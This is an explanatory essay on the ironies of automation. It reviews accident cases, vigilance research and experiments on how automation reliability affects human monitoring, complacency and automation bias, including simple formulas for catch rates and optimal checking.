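# The ironies of automation: why people watch reliable machines less closely, and what that implies for human oversight of AI

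## What are the ironies of automation?

The ironies of automation are the ways automating a task can produce the opposite of what its designers wanted, above all by making people's remaining work harder. The name comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper by a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants. The paper concerns a job that automation creates, in which a person watches a machine that nearly always works and takes over when it does not. The same job exists on flight decks and ships' bridges, and people who supervise AI systems now do a version of it.

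In one example from the 1980s, a Boeing 747-SP was flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet from Taipei to San Francisco when one of its four engines lost power. The uneven thrust swung the nose toward the failed engine. The autopilot kept the aircraft on course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit. With the autopilot off, the aircraft fell into a steep spiral, and the pilots did not understand what was happening. Seconds before the aircraft would have hit the ocean, the forces of the dive pulled the landing gear out of its housing, which slowed the aircraft enough for the crew to regain control and land in San Francisco. Strauch, who helped investigate the accident for the US National Transportation Safety Board, recounts it in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that reuses Bainbridge's title. The investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring his instruments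 properly and thought he could probably have avoided the accident by taking manual control as soon as the engine failed.

The reliability of automation is the share of cases in which it acts correctly, and its failure rate is the share in which it does not. The catch rate is the share of those failures that the person overseeing the automation notices in time. Complacency means checking automation less often or less closely than its possible failures call for, and the investigators came close to accusing the captain of it. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a crew ignores a failing engine because no alarm has sounded.

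The vigilance decrement is people's tendency to miss more rare signals the longer they keep watch. It doesn't require misplaced trust in a machine, and appears even in people watching for an occasional brighter flash among dim ones. Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The 747's pilots lacked it during the dive, even though they had working instruments in front of them. The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty operators have in taking over from automation when they haven't been controlling the process themselves. The "loop" is the cycle of acting, seeing the result and acting again.

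### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge begins with designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove them from the system. But designers make errors too, and she thought these were a major source of operating problems, though she had no figures because the people who collected them were reluctant to publish. Operators are also still left with whatever the designers cannot work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody put together with human abilities in mind. In an automatic plant, the remaining tasks are to monitor the automation and, when it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced.

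Taking over from an automated system takes manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and quickly, with few adjustments. A novice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. The experienced operator knows how far to move a control and when, but this skill deteriorates without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent his time monitoring may be a novice again. He has to wait for the effect of each action instead of anticipating it. If the effect looks odd, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged the adjustment, and correcting his own mistakes adds to his work.

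Strauch finds that a cruise ship accident fits this description almost exactly, but I think it fits only partly. The second mate saw the ship turning more and more sharply under its automatic navigation system, so he switched the system off and steered by hand, which made the swings larger. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people aboard. The mate did set the ship oscillating, but he also didn't know that the captain and staff captain had entered unsuitable settings before leaving the bridge. Nothing in the account suggests that he had once steered better, so the accident is better evidence that missing information causes harm than that skills fade.

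Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge of the process, and Bainbridge saw two obstacles to acquiring and keeping it. People easily retrieve only what they use often, and she asks readers to think of a subject they passed a school exam in and have not thought about since. Operators also develop this knowledge only by trying something and seeing whether it works. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is no substitute, because the learner has no framework for understanding the facts. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that the people monitoring them had gained by running the process by hand, which the next generation would not have done. The usual term, "deskilling", therefore covers both operators who lose a skill and successors who never acquire it.

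Even a fully skilled operator may be unready to take over from the automation. Someone who controls a process by hand keeps a current mental picture of it, which Bainbridge called working storage. It consists more of predictions, past decisions and planned actions than of raw readings, and it overlaps heavily with what later researchers called situation awareness. Building this picture takes time, so manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time, and if he must act quickly, he acts on minimal information.

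The operator takes over because something has gone wrong, so the usual actions may not work. He then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier workload. How much this matters depends on the speed of the process. Bainbridge accepted manual shutdown where a plant can safely wait several minutes while someone works out what is happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she thought only a reliable automatic response would be adequate.

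### Why watching is hard

Having the operator watch and call a supervisor when something looks wrong may not be enough, because the supervisor may be out of practice too. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada. The operators there mistook them for signs of a harmless gap in the flow of oil. They twice ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, which drove more oil out through the break. The supervisors they called in agreed with the diagnosis. Strauch reports that more than 17 hours passed before anyone in the control centre learned from the site that the pipeline had burst, and over 800,000 gallons escaped.

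Bainbridge relied on the British psychologist Norman Mackworth for the claim that people also miss things. During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for blips from German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study the problem, and he devised the Clock Test, in which a pointer moves in regular steps and the observer must report an occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Research Council, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour and more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. Experiments with many other tasks produced the same pattern, and at least half of the final loss occurred in the first 15 minutes.

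From this Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, and that monitoring for unlikely faults was therefore "humanly impossible". The experiments support a weaker claim. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University in Canada, reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85 to about 75 per cent, and in the others from around 70 to slightly above 50. Such losses are serious in a task like submarine detection, but people still detected more than half of the signals. Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which supports Bainbridge's claim about motivation.

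The numbers from these tests are hard to apply to a control room for other reasons too. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and showed little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. A control room is more like that arrangement than like a single clock. However, the three laboratory curves come from tests with about 30 signals an hour, and people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. A well-run plant may go for weeks without a fault, so the laboratory figures could easily overstate the share of faults its operators would detect.

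Researchers also disagree about what it is that declines. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell signals from noise, separates the ability to tell them apart from the willingness to report one. It measures the ability as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of signals that the observer reports, F is the share of non-signals that the observer reports by mistake, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose that during a watch H falls from 84 to 50 per cent while F falls from 16 to about 2 per cent. Then d′ is roughly 2 at the start and roughly 2 at the end. The observer misses far more signals but sees as well as before, and has only come to demand stronger evidence before speaking up.

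In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory reported a shift of this kind, while J. Mackworth and Taylor reported a fall in d′ the same year. The conflict has not been fully resolved. *The vigilance decrement* adds that an observer who looks away or daydreams for part of the watch would produce figures much like a mixture of the two. The difference matters in practice because better feedback might cure a reluctance to report but would probably do less for an observer whose perception has dulled.

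Bainbridge's response to failing attention was an alarm connected to a sound, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm system breaks. A common method was to make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also claims that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has been operating acceptably for a long period. She cites no experiment for this, and it does not follow from Mackworth's work, which concerns decline within a single watch. Her claim is about complacency, since it concerns how a long record of good performance affects the person watching.

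Three years earlier, Wiener and Curry (1980) had listed the same issue as a research question in *Flight-Deck Automation*, but their guess was different. They thought operators of very unreliable equipment would expect faults and handle them well, while operators of very reliable equipment would have few faults to detect. They suspected that an intermediate level might be the most insidious, because operators would think the equipment was highly reliable and be unable to cope when it failed. Experiments on how reliability affects checking came later.

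### The impossible task

Bainbridge thought another difficulty more serious than wandering attention. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which can require special training or displays, for example in a batch process whose variables should follow a particular path over time. Checking is harder still when designers can specify the decisions completely. A computer then makes them faster than a person can, weighing more factors against more exact criteria, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge, at some higher level, whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task", because if the company brought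 in the computer to make decisions for which human judgement was inadequate, that same judgement is a poor guide to which decisions to accept.

This problem is a logical one, so even a perfectly alert operator with perfectly preserved skills would face it. How serious it is depends on how closely checking a decision resembles making it. A pilot can see that the airspeed is dangerously low without being able to compute the most economical descent, and in cases like that a weaker decision-maker can catch the gross errors of a stronger one. Bainbridge's conclusion is much harder to escape when there is no independent sign of a bad decision until the damage is done.

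Bainbridge also described monitoring without the skill to take over as a very boring but very responsible job, with no opportunity to acquire or maintain the qualities that the responsibility demands. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed plant, but it has a parallel in aviation, where Wiener and Curry noticed that many crew members regularly turned off the autopilot to maintain their flying skills.

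In a plant with frequent alarms, operators gain experience of controlling and thinking about the process during an ordinary day. When a plant almost never needs them, that experience has to come from training instead. Bainbridge wrote that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. But Strauch observes that training costs money and brings in no revenue, and that companies see little sense in paying for more of it than regulators require.

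### Before and after 1983

Many of these ideas were already being discussed when Bainbridge wrote. She drew on process control research from the 1970s that compared experienced and inexperienced operators. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, investigators found operator errors among its causes, and managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators from such systems altogether. Strauch places Bainbridge's paper among the works that explained why removing them would make matters worse.

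In aviation, Wiener and Curry had already suggested that flight-deck automation might have passed its optimum. One of their cases was an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that flew into the ground near Miami in December 1972. The crew had become absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was descending, even though an altitude alert had sounded. Their evidence on skill loss was weaker. They knew of no accident in which investigators had cited it, and relied on the impressions of training staff, one of whom had doubled the en-route training time for co-pilots moving from the highly automated L-1011 to the older Boeing 707. They also credited one form of automation, the ground proximity warning system, with dramatically reducing crashes into terrain. Bainbridge later made a single argument that applied to any automated process, rather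 than presenting accidents and a list of open questions as Wiener and Curry had.

Later writers have mostly found that the argument still holds. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed case studies from three fields that depend on complex technology. They concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. They also found a new irony in cloud computing, where cheap resources let developers bypass company procedures and build less dependable systems. Because they relied on published or reported cases, they could not tell how widespread these problems were.

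Strauch doubted that anyone could resolve the ironies. As long as no system is free of faults, the public will want a person on hand, and that person will be in the position Bainbridge described. He added problems that she had not foreseen. Automation can hide a pilot's weak skills until those skills are needed, and designers keep adding functions faster than companies can train people to use them. He wrote that research had yet to supply, among other things, procedures that let operators use automation fully while staying vigilant and keeping their skills. He also quoted Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, on what she calls the automation conundrum: the more reliable and robust the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

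Yet Strauch also reported that accidents had become rarer. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. Writing in 2017, he dated the last fatal one involving a commercial jet to 2013. He credited better hardware, software, procedures, oversight and training. Safety can improve in this way even while the ironies persist. If r is the reliability of the automation and c is the overseer's catch rate, the share of cases that end in an unnoticed failure is (1 − r)(1 − c). With a reliability of 99 per cent and a catch rate of 90 per cent, that is 1 case in 1,000. If reliability rises to 99.9 per cent and the catch rate falls to 50 per cent, it is 1 in 2,000, so the system is safer although the overseer now misses half of the failures. But if reliability rises only to 99.5 per cent and the catch rate still falls to 50 per cent, it is 1 in 400,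 so the system is less safe than before even though the machine is more reliable.

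## Do people watch reliable automation less closely?

In some experiments, people caught a smaller share of a machine's failures when it failed less often, and in others its reliability made no significant difference. The experiment that began this line of research found that a different factor, whether reliability stayed the same over time, had a large effect. There is least evidence about machines that almost never fail, which Bainbridge's argument is mostly about.

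Investigators first used "complacency" as a label after something had gone wrong. In the 1970s, NASA's aviation incident reporting system had a code for it, defined as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Investigators can too easily infer this state of mind from the incident itself, reasoning that a pilot who missed a fault must have been complacent. An experimenter can avoid this circular reasoning by deciding how often the machine fails and counting how many of the failures people catch.

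### A machine that never changes

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people and a simulated flight task on a desktop computer. An earlier technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes what appears to be the first of the 1993 paper's two experiments, in which 24 adults did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, and supervised an automated system that monitored four temperature and pressure gauges.

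Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, each moving the pointer on one of the gauges away from its normal position. If the automation detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected it in four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. For some people the automation always detected 87.5 per cent of malfunctions, which left two per block for them to catch. For others it always detected 56.25 per cent, which left seven. For the rest it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the final session to simulate a total failure.

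In the first ten minutes, the share of failures people caught did not differ significantly between those monitoring automation with constant reliability and those monitoring automation with alternating reliability. In every later block, the alternating group caught significantly more failures, and the gap grew. After the fourth block, the alternating group caught more than 80 per cent of failures, while the constant group's catch rate stayed low. When the automation stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but still did not reach the alternating group's level.

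Average reliability cannot explain this difference. The automation detected about 72 per cent of malfunctions overall for the alternating group, and the same percentage for the constant group when its two halves are combined. Response times were also the same, so the alternating group did not gain accuracy by responding more slowly, and both groups had detected malfunctions well when they did the whole job by hand. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms a fixed view of a device on first using it and the view strengthens each time the device behaves the same way. On this account, people whose automation kept changing never settled on a view of it, so they continued to monitor it.

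The instructions may also have contributed. The experimenters told people to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that people had to catch whatever it missed. Someone who conscientiously followed the first instruction would have checked the gauges less. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much the checks mattered compared with the other jobs.

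In another condition, monitoring the gauges was the only job. People detected failures very efficiently, and whether reliability was constant or alternating made no difference. So they could see the failures, and the low catch rate came from having other things to do. This distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth produced in people whose only task was to watch a pointer. It also fits poorly with Bainbridge's account, in which the operator is bored because there is too little to do. However, even the more reliable automation in these experiments failed 12 times an hour, so a person watching only the gauges did not wait long for a failure.

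### Does the level of reliability matter?

Within the constant group, catch rates did not differ significantly between people whose automation detected 87.5 per cent of malfunctions and people whose automation detected 56.25 per cent, which Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. In this experiment, constant reliability lowered the catch rate, but the level of reliability had no demonstrated effect. The experiment therefore poorly supports the claim that people check a machine less as it becomes more reliable. If anything, it counts against that claim, because people with the less reliable automation had to deal with seven failures every ten minutes, which was ample evidence that it was unreliable.

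But the comparison between the two levels was weak. If the experimenters divided the 24 people evenly, only six worked with each constant level of reliability. A person with two failures to catch in a block can score only 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so the figures for the more reliable automation must have been noisy. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the automation had been between 99 and 100 per cent reliable. That may be right, but they tested no automation that was more than 87.5 per cent reliable.

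Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used the same kind of simulation in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, with reliabilities of 90 and 65 per cent. They mainly wanted to know who should decide when automation takes over the joystick task. In their first experiment, a measure of engagement computed from electrical activity in the brain determined this for half of the participants. In the second, half of the participants decided by pressing a key. In both experiments, each of the others received a schedule copied from one of these participants. Each experiment began with 40 students, 36 of whom were included in the analysis.

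In the first experiment, reliability had no reported effect on the catch rate. In the second, people caught 90.9 per cent of the failures of the less reliable automation and 79.6 per cent of the failures of the more reliable automation, a statistically significant difference. They therefore missed more than twice as large a share when the automation was more reliable. But fewer failures went unnoticed overall with the more reliable automation, because it failed less often. The less reliable automation failed on 35 per cent of malfunctions and people missed 9.1 per cent of those failures, so about 3.2 per cent of malfunctions got past both. The more reliable automation failed on 10 per cent and people missed 20.4 per cent of those failures, so about 2 per cent got past both.

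Bailey and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to monitor a highly reliable system, and they connect this with earlier findings that reliability builds trust. Their design cannot exclude the possibility that people catch fewer failures because a more reliable machine leaves fewer to find. People miss a larger share of rare signals even in vigilance tests with no machine to trust. An experimenter can separate these explanations by varying both how often malfunctions occur and what share of them the automation handles. If one machine fails on 10 per cent of 100 malfunctions and another on 50 per cent of 20, both leave ten failures for the person to find, so any difference in the catch rate would have to come from something other than the number of failures.

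These results are also in tension with the constancy effect. Bailey and colleagues kept each person at one level of reliability, which by the reasoning of the 1992 report should have made everyone complacent, but average catch rates ranged from about 77 to 91 per cent. Two features of their task might account for this. The automation sometimes took over the joystick, which freed attention for the gauges. Participants also had to remember readings from several other displays around the screen, which would have kept their eyes moving. If either explanation is correct, the low catch rates in the original experiment depended on its particular mix of tasks and would not occur with every machine that performs steadily.

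Two further experiments used automation that was closer in reliability to real equipment. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. They report that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. As reliability rose, trust rose and monitoring got worse. Monitoring also declined as people gained experience with the system, and it was poorer when the displays demanded more thought. Bailey's 2004 doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, describes what appear to be the same two experiments, so the two works should count as one piece of evidence. In the dissertation, Bailey also found that people who said they trusted automation more and used it more often monitored worse overall.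 This makes trust a plausible link between reliability and checking, but it does not show that trust causes the lapses. People who miss failures would think the machine works better than it does, and would trust it more for that reason.

| Experiment | Reliability | Other work for the person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 1992 report, 24 people | Constant at 87.5% or 56.25%, or alternating between them | Joystick and fuel | Catch rate above 80% after the fourth block when alternating, low when constant; no significant difference between the two constant levels |
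| Parasuraman and colleagues, 1993, monitoring only | Constant or alternating | None | Very efficient detection; no effect of variations in reliability |
| Bailey and colleagues, first experiment, 36 people analysed | 90% or 65% | Joystick (partly automated), fuel, remembering displays | No effect of reliability reported |
| Bailey and colleagues, second experiment, 36 people analysed | 90% or 65% | As above, with some people choosing when to automate the joystick task | Catch rate 79.6% at high reliability, 90.9% at low |
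| Bailey and Scerbo, two experiments | Several levels, including realistic ones | Flying by hand | Monitoring worse with higher reliability and with more experience |

On balance, the evidence suggests that the level of reliability does affect how closely people watch automation, since the two findings of no effect come from small comparisons. The size of the effect is much less certain. Only one pair of catch rates in the table compares two levels of reliability. The rates differ by 11 percentage points, and part of that difference may be due to the number of signals.

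### The first failure

People respond especially poorly to a failure that follows a long run of correct operation. Human factors researchers call this the first-failure effect. At the first failure, people don't yet know from experience that the machine can fail or what failure looks like. An average over many failures can hide this effect. Most of the data in the gauge experiments came from people who had already met several failures, so even the low catch rates may overstate how well people oversee a machine that has never failed.

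To study the first failure, an experimenter has to let the machine work perfectly and then make it fail once. Bailey and Scerbo included a test of this kind, with a single failure over three sessions. The method needs many participants because each person provides only one result, caught or missed. If 10 out of 20 people catch the failure, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 27 to 73 per cent. The experimenter cannot repeat the test on the same people, because the next failure would no longer be their first.

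In all of these experiments, the automation failed to flag a malfunction, and nothing directed the person to the relevant gauge. Machines also fail by giving a wrong warning or recommendation. The person is then already paying attention to the case, so catching the error depends on whether they examine the evidence and are willing to overrule the machine.

*System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* describes an experiment in which participants responded to a system's alerts about simulated tracings of a baby's heart rate. The system had low reliability in one condition, had high reliability in another, and made a single error in a third. People were more likely to respond appropriately when an alert was correct than when it was incorrect, and in the single-error condition nobody rejected the incorrect alert. That last result comes from one error in one artificial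 task. Excessive trust in the system could explain it, but so could caution, because overlooking a baby in distress is usually worse than making an unnecessary check.

People do not always rely too heavily on good advice, either. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people a decision aid that was 60, 85 or 96 per cent reliable. The two better aids improved their ability to tell signals from noise. But earlier studies had found that people with an aid fall well short of the best performance they could achieve with it, and Bartlett and McCarley wanted to know whether this held at different levels of reliability. The best possible performance can be surprisingly high. If a person and an aid make independent errors, and the person weighs the strength of both sets of evidence correctly, their combined ability is

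d′(together) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

Suppose a person and an automated aid each have a sensitivity (d′) of 2. If signals and non-signals are equally common, each alone would be right about 84 per cent of the time. Together they could reach a d′ of about 2.8 and be right about 92 per cent of the time. They can fall short of this if the person accepts the aid's mistakes, but also if the person overrules it when it is right, so an overseer can use a reliable machine badly without being complacent.

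### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) give the most developed explanation of these findings in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of experiments on complacency and automation bias. They argue that the two, which researchers had usually treated separately, overlap and that attention is central to both. In their account, a person first acquires a tendency to check less. This tendency depends on the machine, including its reliability and consistency, and on the person's attitudes to technology. Whether it changes behaviour then depends on the situation. Someone with nothing else to do may keep checking the automated task, while someone with several manual tasks shifts attention from the automated task to those.

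The person then looks at the automated task less often, or looks without taking in what the display means. If the machine makes a recommendation, the person may see evidence against it but give that evidence too little weight. While the machine works correctly, none of this causes harm, so the person learns that checking less is harmless and checks even less. Noticing a failure makes the person check more. If the person misses a failure, the result is either an error of omission, where nobody acts because no warning came, or an error of commission, where the person acts on wrong advice.

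The loop in this account is easy to express in numbers. If r is again reliability and c the catch rate, and missed failures leave no trace, the failure rate that the overseer sees is

(1 − r) × c

instead of 1 − r. When the automation fails in 12.5 per cent of cases and the overseer catches half of the failures, the machine appears to fail in about 6 per cent of cases. If the catch rate then drops to a quarter, the machine appears to fail in about 3 per cent. It has not improved, but the overseer has less and less reason to check it. The gauge experiments met this condition, because a pointer that nobody corrected went back to normal by itself after ten seconds. In a real plant a missed failure often has visible effects, and those would interrupt the loop, although perhaps only after the damage.

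However, learning from the number of failures cannot explain the constancy effect. People whose automation always detected 56.25 per cent of malfunctions met more failures than people whose automation alternated in reliability, so they should have been more watchful if the number of failures were what mattered. Parasuraman and Manzey's account can accommodate the result by treating consistency as a separate influence, but it does not predict how large that influence is relative to that of reliability.

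The claim that attention moves to the manual tasks has better, though uneven, support. The strongest evidence is that complacency disappeared when monitoring was the only task. A companion experiment in the 1992 report also supports the claim. Automation took over one of three tasks for ten minutes at a time, and people steered more accurately when it handled the gauges or the fuel. The experimenters had also built small deviations into the automated tasks, and people reported half of them in the joystick task, 40 per cent in the gauge task and a quarter in the fuel task. Parasuraman and colleagues judged this supervision adequate for the joystick and the gauges but less so for the fuel. These figures rely on what people remembered at the end of a block, and the experimenters did not ask after every block because they did not want to encourage people to search for deviations.

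If the constant group neglected the gauges to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, it should have done those jobs better than the alternating group. In the main experiment, it did not do them significantly better. Parasuraman and colleagues took this as a strength, because it meant that the alternating group had not caught more failures by neglecting its other work. But it is unclear what the constant group did with the attention it saved. Perhaps extra attention was of little use in jobs that people already did about as well as they could, or perhaps some of it went to none of the tasks. The experimenters recorded key presses but not eye movements, so they could not distinguish a person who never looked at a gauge from one who looked but did not notice that the pointer had moved.

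The role of personal attitudes is less certain. Bailey and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire that measures "complacency potential" by asking about attitudes to everyday automated devices. In the first experiment, people with high scores could recall about 55 per cent of the display readings when the screen went blank, compared with 73 per cent for people with low scores. This suggests that high scorers had poorer situation awareness, but the researchers did not report a matching difference in the share of failures caught. The questionnaire may therefore not be a good way to choose who should oversee a machine.

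Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. This fits an attentional account, since practice teaches people to recognise a fault when they look at it, whereas complacency affects whether they look. Practice with a machine that works also gives people more evidence that it works, which is consistent with the decline with experience that Bailey and Scerbo observed. The finding about simple practice does not cover exercises in which the machine fails or periods in which the operator takes the task back.

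Parasuraman and Manzey reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, which they found in experts and novices and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it. Adding a second reader therefore does not guarantee an independent check, because both people may trust the machine's answer too much.

Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, simulated an operator with a connectionist model, a network of simple connected units that changes with experience. The simulated operator became complacent, and the model reproduced the effects of variable reliability, task complexity, and handing the task back to the operator from time to time. This suggests that ordinary learning could produce complacency without any self-satisfaction on the operator's part, which counts against the old definition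 from the incident reports. The simulation is weaker evidence that people work this way, because the main results were already known when they built the model, and other models might fit those results equally well. A better test would be to predict the catch rate at a level of reliability nobody had yet tried.

### From minutes to years

Automation in these experiments fails far more often than the systems that prompted the research. Automation that leaves two malfunctions to the operator every ten minutes fails 12 times an hour, about 100,000 times as often as a system that fails once in a year of continuous operation. Researchers need enough failures to calculate a catch rate, so they mostly measure how people supervise equipment that would be too unreliable for any airline or power company to accept.

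Extending the results to rarer failures requires an assumption about how the catch rate changes with the failure rate. Bailey and colleagues report a catch rate of 90.9 per cent when 35 per cent of cases are failures and 79.6 per cent when 10 per cent are. If the relationship is a straight line, the catch rate will still be about 75 per cent when the machine fails once in 1,000 cases. If the catch rate instead falls by the same amount each time failures become ten times rarer, it will be about 38 per cent. Both curves fit the two data points exactly, though the second cannot hold for very rare failures because it gives a catch rate below zero when the machine fails once in 100,000 cases.

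On both curves, the total number of unnoticed failures falls as reliability rises. At 90 per cent reliability, about 1 malfunction in 49 got past both the machine and the person. At 99.9 per cent, it would be roughly 1 in 4,000 on the first curve and 1 in 1,600 on the second. Any machine in this task that failed in less than 2 per cent of cases would leave fewer unnoticed failures than the 90 per cent machine did, even if its overseer caught none of them. But the person contributes less and less, which matters a great deal if the remaining failures are the most harmful ones, or if somebody has justified using the machine on the grounds that a person is watching it.

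Other differences between the laboratory and the workplace could have raised or lowered the number of missed failures. The participants in the 1992 report knew that the automation would miss some malfunctions, and they supervised it for only about 100 minutes in total, so they couldn't develop the confidence that comes from years without a fault. That probably made them more watchful than a real operator. But they had only ten minutes of practice, nobody would be hurt if they missed a fault, and each fault vanished after ten seconds. A pilot has much more training and much more to lose, and a real fault often lasts long enough to set off another alarm or for a colleague to notice it. The experiments establish that people with other work to do can miss failures they would easily see if they were looking for them, but not how often operators in a particular cockpit or control room would catch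 them.

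## Is checking less a mistake or a sensible use of attention?

Checking a machine less can be sensible when the machine rarely fails and the overseer has other work to do. To show that someone was complacent, a researcher therefore has to know how much checking was warranted, given the machine's possible failures. Counting missed failures isn't enough to show complacency, because anyone who divides attention between several tasks will miss some.

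Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, raised this objection with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and again in 2003. In his view, a missed failure proves complacency only if the operator looked at the display less often than an optimal observer would have. Even an operator who checks as often as is worthwhile will sometimes miss a brief fault while looking elsewhere. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's further complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals when poor system design may be at fault.

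The gauge experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993 did not meet Moray's standard. It had no record of eye movements and no optimal rate of checking for comparison, so nobody could tell whether people looked too rarely when the automation's reliability was constant or too often when it alternated. The alternating group did its other tasks about as well as the constant group, though, so its extra vigilance seems to have had little downside.

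### The best rate of checking

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The researchers' model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to published data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as the complacency account would predict. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency.

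It may seem strange that a sensible person would check a good machine as often as a poor one. A simplified version of the gauge task shows one way this can happen. Suppose that failures begin at a rate of λ per second and each lasts D seconds. Each look at the gauges costs k in lost attention to other work, and each missed failure costs L. Someone who looks every T seconds, where T is at least D, catches a share D/T of the failures. The net benefit of looking, per second, is

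(λ × D × L − k) / T

If the part in brackets is positive, the person should look every D seconds and catch everything, and if it is negative, they should never look. A change in reliability matters only if it changes the sign of that part.

In the gauge task, each failure lasted ten seconds. If a machine fails twice every ten minutes, checking it is worthwhile when a missed failure is more than 30 times as bad as the effort of one look. If it fails seven times, the threshold is about nine. So if a miss is 50 times as bad as a look, a sensible person checks both machines equally often, and if it is 20 times as bad, a sensible person checks only the less reliable one. For a ten-second failure that happens once a year, a miss would have to be more than about three million times as bad as a look to make checking worthwhile.

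In practice, a glance during a lull barely interrupts other work, while a glance in the middle of a difficult manoeuvre may seriously disrupt it. When glances differ in this way, the best rate of checking falls gradually as failures become rarer. Whether or not they differ, the best rate depends on how the researcher weighs the disruption from checking against the harm from a miss, and a person who seems complacent under one weighting can seem efficient under another. Moray's test is therefore hard to apply unless the operator and the researcher agree on how bad a miss is.

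### A label or an explanation?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, attacked the concept of complacency more broadly. They used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation in terms of states of mind that researchers have adopted without giving it scientific content. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove them false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

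The first charge has plenty of support. Aerossurance's article draws on a 2012 conference paper by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, who found that earlier writers had defined complacency in terms of boredom, overconfidence, contentment, overreliance and a low index of suspicion, among other things. An investigator who blames a missed warning on complacency, and the complacency on overconfidence, has learned nothing new about why the operator missed it.

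The label "complacency" has also spread to the railways. When the UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined accidents and near misses involving track workers back to 2005, it classified 75 per cent of them under "complacency and over familiarity". In one near miss, near Doncaster in May 2015, a team had walked back from its work site along a line that was open to trains. Nothing had happened, so the team did the same after lunch. All of its members later agreed that complacency was a factor. But they were not monitoring any automation, and calling them complacent adds little to saying that they repeated something that had worked. Aerossurance warns that the 75 per cent figure may reflect investigators choosing a convenient label.

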